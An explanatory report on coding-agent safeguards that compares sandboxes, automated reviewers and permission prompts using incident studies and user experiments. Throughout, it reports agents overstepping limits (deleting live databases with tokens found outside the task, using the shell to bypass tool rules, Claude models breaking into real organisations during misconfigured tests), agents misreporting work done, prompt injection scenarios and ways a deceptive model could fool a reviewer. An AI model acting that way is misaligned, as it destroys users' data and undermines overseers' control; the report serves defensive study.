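Consider the test script from earlier that secretly reads the user's SSH key. In Claude Code with the reviewer on and the sandbox off, a rule that allows `npm test` lets the command run without review. Without such a rule, the reviewer still has little reason to block the command, because it matches what the user asked for. The script can then send the key out. Codex's default network limit would prevent this.

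Codex's reviewer never examines a command that deletes uncommitted work in the project folder, because the command stays within the sandbox. Claude Code's reviewer would normally examine it, along with the result of `git status`.

A third option is to use a sandbox and also review commands that stay inside it. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions, half of which need to leave the sandbox, and the reviewer misses one in ten.

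| Arrangement | Blocked by the reviewer | Run inside the sandbox | Run with full access |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reviewer, no sandbox | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Sandbox, with review only at its boundary | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Sandbox, with review of every command | 90 | 5 | 5 |

Adding a boundary halves the number of dangerous actions that run with full access. Reviewing only at that boundary lets 50 dangerous actions run inside it, which may be tolerable if the project has a recent backup and no valuable credentials. The third arrangement lets the fewest dangerous actions run, both with full access and inside the boundary, but it requires far more reviews. The reviewer would probably miss more than one in ten commands with hidden effects, so these numbers understate how much the sandbox matters for those commands.

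Claude Code users can get close to the third arrangement by turning on the sandbox as well. Since 23 September, sandboxed commands have also had to wait for review when Anthropic runs the review on its own servers. The agent lists the websites a command needs, and the reviewer can approve those sites for that command only. As with Zed's narrow requests, approving one download doesn't give access to the rest of the machine.

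OpenAI requires its own staff to use a sandbox. The configuration it describes turns on the automatic reviewer, prevents employees from choosing full access, and restricts network access. Anthropic also recommended isolated environments for auto mode when it launched the feature in March. The reviewer has improved since then, but the default still doesn't include that isolation.

#### How Codex's reviewer differs

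Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Codex's receives tool output and the agent's visible messages. It can therefore check where a job number came from, and OpenAI lets it look up missing facts as long as it changes nothing. But planted text can then reach the reviewer as well as the agent. It is hard to say which design is better, and Apollo's open questions include how much a reviewer should see.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection attempts. The 99.3% covers only attempts to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. These results don't show that Codex's reviewer is better than Claude Code's at catching overeager actions, because OpenAI invented its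 cases and Anthropic used real ones. During OpenAI's attack exercises, testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still deny it.

Neither company considers its reviewer sufficient protection against a model that hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could write requests that look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's stated reasons, so it can still catch a deceptive model whose actions break a rule. It would miss one whose individual actions all look normal, though Anthropic says monitoring the model's reasoning could help catch it.

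### When a person should still review

Anthropic doesn't recommend relying on auto mode for everything. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves.

Claude Code supports this to some extent. The reviewer blocks production deployments by default, so a user often finds out when the agent attempts one unasked. But the reviewer may allow a deployment the user has asked for, and the user may still want to check the exact command before it runs. Users can write a rule that forces a prompt for chosen commands, such as `git push`, even in auto mode, although the rule matches the text of the command and so has the same weakness as the filters described earlier.

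The advice also assumes that users know when the stakes are high. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a test database has no reason to switch to manual review, and if the agent connects to the live database by mistake, the automated reviewer may be the only check. Where such a mistake would be disastrous, it is safer to keep the production password away from the agent and have a person carry out the final step.

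## How much of the recorded harm isolation would have prevented

The three views differ first on how much damage a boundary can prevent. Public reports of past damage can partly settle this. They suggest that a sandbox around the project folder could have stopped three to five in ten cases of damage to files. Damage to live databases and cloud services depends much more on which credentials the agent could find.

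### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues, a team led from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The team excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

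The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. Nearly half of the reports therefore describe only potential harm.

The team's harm figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, excluding reports that omit the relevant detail. Agents wrongly wrote to files in 44% of these cases, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In some cases, they replaced working source code with placeholder text or deleted entire drives.

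Users could not fully recover from the harm in 40% of the cases where the outcome is known. In 23% they lost everything affected, such as personal documents without a backup, and in 17% they lost part of it, such as work they had not yet committed to Git. The harm was easy to repair in another 31% and took substantial effort to repair in the remaining 29%. In 68% of the cases that record the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

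### What a project-only sandbox could have reached

The harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14% and secrets such as SSH keys in 13%. Different limits would have protected different files and secrets, so the table shows roughly how much of the reported harm each set of limits could have stopped.

| Limits on the agent's commands | Harm within reach | Share of cases |
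| :- | :- | :- |
| Write only to the project | Damage to system files and personal files | About 29% |
| Read and write only in the project | The same damage, plus harm to secrets stored elsewhere | About 42% |
| Write only to the project, with no network | The same damage, plus leaks from any folder | About 46% |

The 46% is the least certain of these figures. It is the sum of all the leaks (17%) and the damage to system and personal files (29%), so it is right only if no case belongs to both groups. It also depends on the secrets having left through a command's own network connection rather than in what the agent sends to the model's provider.

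All three estimates are probably too high as forecasts, because agents often had a good reason to work outside the project folder. Package managers write to shared directories, and many programs read settings from the home folder. In one report, an agent installing a tool server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, losing all the user's server configurations and tokens. A sandbox would have blocked the first write, but a user who wanted the server installed might well have approved the change.

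The estimates may be too low for the worst losses. Most programmers keep their code in Git, but family photographs and tax records often have no second copy. Damage outside the project was therefore probably harder to undo than damage inside it. Zhong and colleagues report location and recovery separately, so their percentages can't confirm this.

Fifty-eight percent of the harm stayed inside the project, where the agent needs write access to do its job. One agent deleted all of a project's code after its user had told it to delete only the files it had created. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An ordinary sandbox doesn't prevent harm of this kind. Frequent commits and backups help, and so does holding back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. Zhong and colleagues built a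 filesystem that does this.

### Why the existing safeguards failed

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one per report. The model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's handling of approvals in 105.

The model's most common failure was taking an action that didn't match what the user wanted (130 reports). In 76 of these, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files it should have archived. In 50 it understood the task but went too far, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly, as in the earlier tilde example. The agent failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports, and prompt injection contributed to only 21.

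Two kinds of harness failure support having the operating system enforce permissions. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell to get around a rule on the built-in tools. In 52, a filter on command text misclassified a command's effects. A sandbox closes both gaps for the files it covers.

Sandboxes themselves contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked legitimate tests and builds until users turned them off, while others let the agent delete project files or leak credentials that the user had shared with the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues also count 80 reports in which the agent acted without the user approving each action, often because the user had turned on YOLO mode. A sandbox could have limited the damage in some of these cases if the user's choice hadn't also turned it off.

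### What public reports can't show

People choose what to report, so these percentages don't measure the odds of harm in an ordinary session. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compiled 487 records of events involving AI agents. They warn that such a collection can't give failure rates or measure how well a safeguard works. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, and there is no comparison group that differed only in having the safeguard.

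One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, and removing those records raised the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

Reports of file damage are biased because they mostly leave out the harm that sandboxes already prevent. A user who loses a home folder is likely to complain in public, but hardly anyone files a report because a sandbox blocked a stray command. Silent theft is probably missing too, since victims can't report what they never notice. In 8% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user knew, the user never found out, and a security researcher reported the case.

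The collections also differ in how often an attacker was involved. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm. Kumar and colleagues recorded real harm in 92 attacks and in 87 failures without an attacker. Different inclusion criteria may explain much of the gap. Kumar and colleagues include events in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output, whereas Wang and colleagues required an agent's own action to have caused the harm. The balance matters because limits on reading and networking mainly stop theft, while limits on writing mainly stop accidents.

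#### Failures that no boundary touches

Isolation looks less important in a broader count of coding-agent failures. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. Of these, 170 involved data loss and 101 involved a security breach.

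A sandbox could plausibly help with some of the 134 cases of destructive commands, the 100 in which an agent got around an access limit, the 44 leaks of secrets and the 24 in which an agent broke the user's system or build process. These counts overlap, so they can't be added. A sandbox does nothing about the 86 cases in which the agent claimed without evidence to have done something, or the 41 in which it wrote insecure code.

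A sandbox would have allowed many of the destructive actions too. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, 23 days' work, and added replacements that did nothing. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and it chose an expensive database that helped run up a $2,400 bill over six months. Any workable sandbox would have had to let the agent create those services, because the developer had asked for them. A spending limit like the one Willison set on Fly.io would have been more useful.

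This study is only a partial check on the Wisconsin figures. Both teams relied heavily on GitHub issues about the same products, so some events may appear in both studies.

#### Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline simulations and ran five current models in them. Most simulations had a control version without the hazard given as the cause in the incident report. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it.

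One simulation was based on a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the simulation, the project's tests used the same database as the live site, so an agent that ran them to check its work wiped the live records. Current models did this in about half of the runs. In the control version, the tests used a temporary database and had no connection to the live one, so no live records were lost in any of the 15 runs.

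Across all the simulations, differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This supports controlling what an agent can reach, at least for the models and situations tested.

Wang and colleagues also tested defences taken from the incident reports or from vendors' later fixes. With allowlists, blocklists, narrower credentials or spending caps in place, the five models together caused harm in 26 of 730 runs, or about 4%. When the researchers adapted some of the scenarios to get around the defence, harm rose to 98 of 352 runs, or about 28%. The totals combine all these defences, so they don't show which kind worked best. A default sandbox would probably allow harm in more than 4% of runs, because many of these defences were fixes for the specific incident being simulated.

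Old reports may also overstate the mistakes current agents make. With the simulation unchanged, 23 of the 108 scenarios produced the reported harm only with older or weaker models. Wang and colleagues also ran the actual Claude Code and Codex products through ten of the destructive scenarios, with approval prompts off. In nine, neither product caused any harm.

In the remaining scenario, both products destroyed files every time. The user had asked the agent to reorganise documents, but some were empty placeholders for files stored in Apple's iCloud. The agent copied the placeholders and deleted the originals. A sandbox would not have prevented this, because the agent needed write access to reorganise the documents.

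### PocketOS: a live database deleted in nine seconds

Zhong and colleagues studied only damage to files, but some of the most expensive mistakes happen on remote services.

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers. Its founder, Jer Crane, described an incident on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the live service. When it encountered mismatched credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud host, Railway.

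The agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, but it could also be used to delete storage. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API to delete the volume that held the live database. Crane says that the database and its regular backups were gone in nine seconds, although the project's rules prohibited destructive actions unless the agent was asked to take them.

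PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the missing data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor with the same date, still lists "significant data loss". Early reports can therefore overstate how permanent the harm is.

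Railway's account differs from Crane's in places. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. He also says narrower tokens existed, while Crane says every token had full power. Both have an interest in where the blame falls, but they agree on the main sequence of events.

#### Which control would have stopped it?

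Hiding the token would have prevented the harm, but a typical sandbox might not have hidden it. Crane doesn't say where the file was. If it was outside the project folder, restricting reads would have kept it from the agent, though Codex and Claude Code usually leave most of the disk readable by default. If it was inside the folder, the sandbox would have let the agent read it. The safest arrangement, which Wang and colleagues also recommend, is to keep production tokens off any machine or account the agent uses.

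A network allowlist would have stopped the request only if it had excluded Railway's API. An agent working on a staging environment hosted by Railway may well need that API, so the user would probably have allowed it. A more precise allowlist wouldn't have helped much either, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query format in which harmless and destructive requests normally go to the same address and the body of the request names the action. To stop the deletion, a proxy would have had to decrypt each request and have a rule that blocked `volumeDelete`.

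A narrower token would have been a better safeguard, depending on how it was limited. Abdelwahab says the token gave access to everything in the account, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted live data. But this token was for managing web domains. If those belonged to the live service, the token would have needed access to the live environment, and might still have been able to delete its storage. A token that could only change domains would have been safe in either case. Crane says Railway had no tokens limited by type of action, and Abdelwahab mentions such limits only for a login system for third-party apps.

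A delay on deletion would have made the request easy to undo, though it would not have prevented it. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the API deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now delays deleting backups too. A delay protects against mistakes by people and scripts as well as agents, and it works even if every other control has failed. However, only the company running the service can provide it, and it can't bring back leaked data.

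Crane doesn't say how Cursor's sandbox and approvals were set, so the case isn't evidence that sandboxes failed, but it does show that a sandbox with ordinary settings could easily have allowed the deletion. The most reliable step PocketOS could have taken was to keep the token away from the agent, and for Railway it was to delay the deletion.

### When the isolation isn't really there

Estimates of what isolation could prevent depend on the boundary working. In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its own boundaries had failed during tests of its models' hacking skills. These tests are much riskier than ordinary coding, but a coding agent's sandbox can be misconfigured in the same way.

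Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a practice machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the exercises, knew. The models found real companies' computers and attacked them. One model also published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

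The incidents went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape by its models. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't detected the intrusions. The first search also missed some runs that had internet access. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January, about six months before the search began.

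In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After closer study, it concluded that the models had also tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

A sandbox should be tested before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Before a series of tests, the model should also try to escape the sandbox under close human supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. Anthropic found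 other misconfigured sandboxes in its internal tests, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

Anthropic also changed its advice on describing the limits to a model. It now recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model it has no access. If that claim is false, the model may mistake a real computer for part of the exercise. Neither wording blocks a connection, so the boundary still needs testing.

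In OpenAI's incident, the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw. A connection test before the run could have caught the open internet access in Anthropic's case, but it would probably not have revealed this flaw.

The benefit of a sandbox depends on how often it is active. A sandbox that could stop 42% of harmful actions but works in only 80% of sessions would stop about 34% of them, assuming its failures are unrelated to how dangerous a session is. The 80% is invented, but coding products do sometimes run without their sandbox. Claude Code, for example, by default runs commands unsandboxed if a program the sandbox needs is missing.

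The home-folder test described earlier checks only the limit on writing. A user can also ask the agent to read a harmless test file in a folder that should be hidden and to contact a website that isn't on the allowlist. The network test should include a program that ignores proxy settings, the kind that got past OpenAI's first Windows prototype. Repeating these checks after an update or settings change is worthwhile, since either could loosen a restriction without any visible sign.

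## Whether permission prompts give users a real choice

Under a restrictive default, users must explicitly choose to take on extra risk, usually by answering a permission prompt. This arrangement fails if they approve whatever appears. Experiments from 2026 suggest that people often do, though how often depends on what the prompt shows and how common dangerous requests are.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

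Anthropic published the largest test in August 2026 to support making its automated reviewer the default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The vendor recorded each answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with its reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

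The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89.0%). The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
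| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command could run only when both the tester and the reviewer approved it, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Asking a person about every command would therefore have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point over the reviewer alone. The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, so the commands that the reviewer missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

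Letting users overrule the reviewer's blocks would have worked badly with these prompts, because testers approved 85% of the commands that the reviewer blocked (800 of 937). Claude Code similarly goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. A prompt that mentioned the reviewer's objection would probably get more refusals, but the experiment didn't include one.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

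Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so showing people fewer prompts of the same kind would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### What the experiment leaves open

The testers had little reason to protect machines that existed only for the study and held nothing of their own. A developer with family photographs on the laptop might read the prompts more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

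Anthropic sells the reviewer, and its post omits both the dangerous commands and the number of harmless prompts the testers refused. That number matters because someone who refuses every prompt will catch every dangerous command, though the company's earlier tests suggest that its reviewer seldom blocks harmless actions. The gap between the testers' 13.6% and the reviewer's 89% is wide enough that moderate flaws in the design probably wouldn't reverse it, but 13.6% may be a poor estimate of how people behave at work.

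The experiment is good evidence that, when the danger is obvious, a reviewer works better than asking the user to approve every action. Its main limitation for choosing a default is that it had no sandbox condition, so it doesn't compare the reviewer with a sandbox, or with a person who answers a few requests to leave one. People may treat those rarer requests differently.

People did much better in a smaller independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this preregistered experiment, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. For example, the assistant tried to read the user's bank transactions and to post publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these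 extra actions. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome and most of these participants approved. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

Yan's participants had less technical knowledge than a typical coding-agent user, but an easier job. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Their only task was to supervise the assistant, and more than a third of the requests were ones they should refuse. Anthropic's testers had coding work to do and saw only one dangerous prompt. The studies differ in too many ways to show which differences mattered, but Yan's result is strong evidence against the idea that people simply won't refuse.

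In another of Yan's groups, a model allowed 8 of the routine actions and sent the other 10 to the participant. That group blocked 53.9% of the extra actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence about developers who see hundreds. Still, it is another reason to doubt that showing fewer prompts is enough.

### Why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

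In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its August figure was 97%, and the company says this suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

The experiment supports that conclusion better than the approval rate does. If 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who judges every prompt perfectly approves 99.9% of them, while a user who never reads them approves 100%. The approval rate hardly distinguishes the two, and Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A better test of whether the prompts work is the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, but usage records don't show this unless someone first identifies which requests were dangerous.

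Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. They probably read plans more closely, because a plan describes the whole approach, usually in ordinary language, and users can change it before the agent has done much work.

But a plan also contains more to disagree with. A programmer may reject one because they prefer a different library or because Claude misunderstood the feature they wanted. The 39% is therefore evidence that users are willing to say no to an agent, but not that they would notice a security problem in a plan. A user approving a plan also can't judge whether every command will be safe, since the agent chooses many of them later.

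### What developers say about their own approvals

Developers describe themselves as more attentive than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could pick more than one description of their habits. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

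In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. That is sensible when attention is limited, but risky requests, such as `python3 setup.py`, don't always look risky. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative approvals contributed to 31 of their 290 reports of damaged or leaked files.

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may still approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven kinds of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers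 who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Probably, people who rely heavily on agents both follow the news about them and stop reading prompts, and the adjustment didn't fully capture this. That is more likely than bad news making people careless. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that warning users about incidents will make them review actions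 more carefully before approving them.

Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to scrutinize requests. This survey and the one by Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' self-reports, so neither can measure how many dangerous requests the respondents would catch.

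### Earlier lessons from phones and browsers

Security researchers had seen these problems long before coding agents existed. In 2010, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Two years later, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions an app requested at installation. People also pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

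Better prompt design can still help. In a large field study of browser warnings published in 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effect depended strongly on how it looked and worked. So the failure of one kind of prompt doesn't show that every kind must fail.

Phones and browsers have moved from asking for everything at installation towards asking when a program needs access, which gives users some context for the request. Coding agents already ask at the moment of use, but their requests are harder to judge. A phone asks about a short list of resources, such as the camera or location, and a person can learn once what each one means. A shell command can do almost anything, and an agent may propose dozens of new ones in an afternoon.

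### Showing what an action would do

Most coding agents give users very little information when asking for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed agents in commercial use and found that most approval prompts consist of a raw command on one line. Products show more detail for other decisions, with a diff for a file edit and a written summary for a plan.

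The text of a command can mislead even an expert. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard way to do this, but what `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it deletes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and the Git history. The user sees the same prompt in both cases and can't tell from it what the command will delete.

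Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval screens lead to better decisions. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions (960 in all), half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, not coding.

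In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless. The request is wrong only because the agent put the full invoices in the file several steps earlier.

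The first screen briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the instruction next to a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices.

| Approval screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
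| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the fourth screen lowered wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided slightly faster with the fourth screen. Neither arrangement had an advantage when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps.

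Only 20 people used each screen, and Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were malicious, far more than in ordinary use, and people who see a bad request every minute or so will look for the next one. If attacks were rare, users might stop reading the fuller screen just as they stop reading the short one.

#### How a harness could find out the effects

For many commands, a program can observe the consequences before the user has to live with them. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system called Caper that does this in four steps:

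1. It saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command in the container, with the network off, and records what the command does.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of the important effects, such as changed files, reads of stored passwords and attempted connections.
4. It keeps the result if the command passes review, or restores the snapshot if it doesn't.

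In one recorded case, the command was `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looks like a routine check of a project's libraries. Caper reduced a 165-kilobyte trace to a 3.4-kilobyte report, which showed that the script had read the project's `.env` file and then tried to connect to outside addresses.

In Caper, a language model makes the decision, not a person. On 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command hid a destructive script, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and at least 35.3% with six other systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the script was harmless. The researchers built these tasks themselves, to expose the weakness of judging commands by their text. But if a model decides better when it can see a command's effects, a person may well too, since someone reading `make clean && make` lacks the same information.

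Existing products offer a weaker version. In Claude Code, users can press Ctrl+E at some shell prompts for an explanation of the command and its risks, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). This may help with an obscure one-line command, but Claude Code produces the explanation without running the command, so it can miss effects that depend on other files. Users also have to ask for the explanation, and people who aren't reading the prompt probably won't.

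### A narrower way to say "always"

A permanent approval, like the one Claude Code offers for `npm test`, may cover much more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to search a sales folder for pricing data. If the user chooses to always allow the search tool, the agent can later search the whole home folder without asking.

An alternative called ConLeash offers several permanent approvals of different scope. For example, the user might allow searches only in the sales folder. ConLeash checks each later request against that approval by looking at where the data come from, where they go, how sensitive they are and what the action changes. Another search in the same folder runs without a prompt, but a search of the home folder triggers a new one.

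Sixteen people tried ConLeash and the usual prompt design, completing three tasks with each. Before the study, 3 of them said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. They chose a permanent approval in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% under the usual design. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of the agent's tool calls, so those ran without another prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference.

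ConLeash's designers ran this small test themselves. It shows that people will accept a narrow permanent approval when a prompt offers one, but it doesn't show whether they make better decisions when the agent tries to go beyond that approval. A narrow approval limits the agent even if the user chose it only to dismiss the prompt. ConLeash relies on a language model to classify each call, which takes nearly five seconds unless the harness has a stored result.

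#### When users choose to decide later

Yan found that people often put off a decision even when they could settle it in advance. In a third group, each of the 35 participants set a rule for each of four actions: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases.

When the assistant did ask, this group approved 66.8% of the actions that went beyond its task. Overall, the share of overreaching actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who reviewed every action individually. All three groups still reported feeling in control.

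In Yan's simulated day, the assistant never needed private data for its assigned work, so a "never" rule would have blocked every unwanted read without interfering with that work. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, though they couldn't have known beforehand that the work wouldn't require private data. Similarly, a user who chooses to be asked before a coding agent accesses the home folder is protected only if they later say no. A sandbox that hides the folder protects them however tired they are.

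### What an informative prompt needs

Users need enough information to judge a request and enough time to read it, so prompts have to be rare. Hossain and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Compared with a short description, their best screen took users about 17 seconds longer per decision and stopped an extra 31% of the forbidden requests.

As a hypothetical example, if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and the screens worked equally well at that rate, users would spend about 15 extra hours reading and refuse about 190 more legitimate requests for each additional dangerous request they stopped. If one prompt in 20 were dangerous, those figures would fall to about 18 minutes and four legitimate requests. Detailed prompts are therefore worth showing only for a small group of unusually risky actions.

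Sandboxing reduces the number of permission requests, but the 720 that remained in OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions are still more than most people would consider carefully. Narrow permanent approvals could settle some of the rest, and an automated reviewer could settle others, but few products combine these methods well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposals and several commercial agents, and found that the commercial ones tend to offer AI review, which users can't always control, as the only alternative to constant requests.

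The prompt should then describe the command's effects instead of showing its text. For the destructive version of `make clean && make`, it could display a warning that the command will delete the source code and the Git history next to the user's request to remove old build files. Salerno and colleagues also recommend stating whether the user can undo the action and how. If the harness can't determine what a command will do, the prompt should indicate that the effects are unknown, because a confident but incomplete summary could be worse than none.

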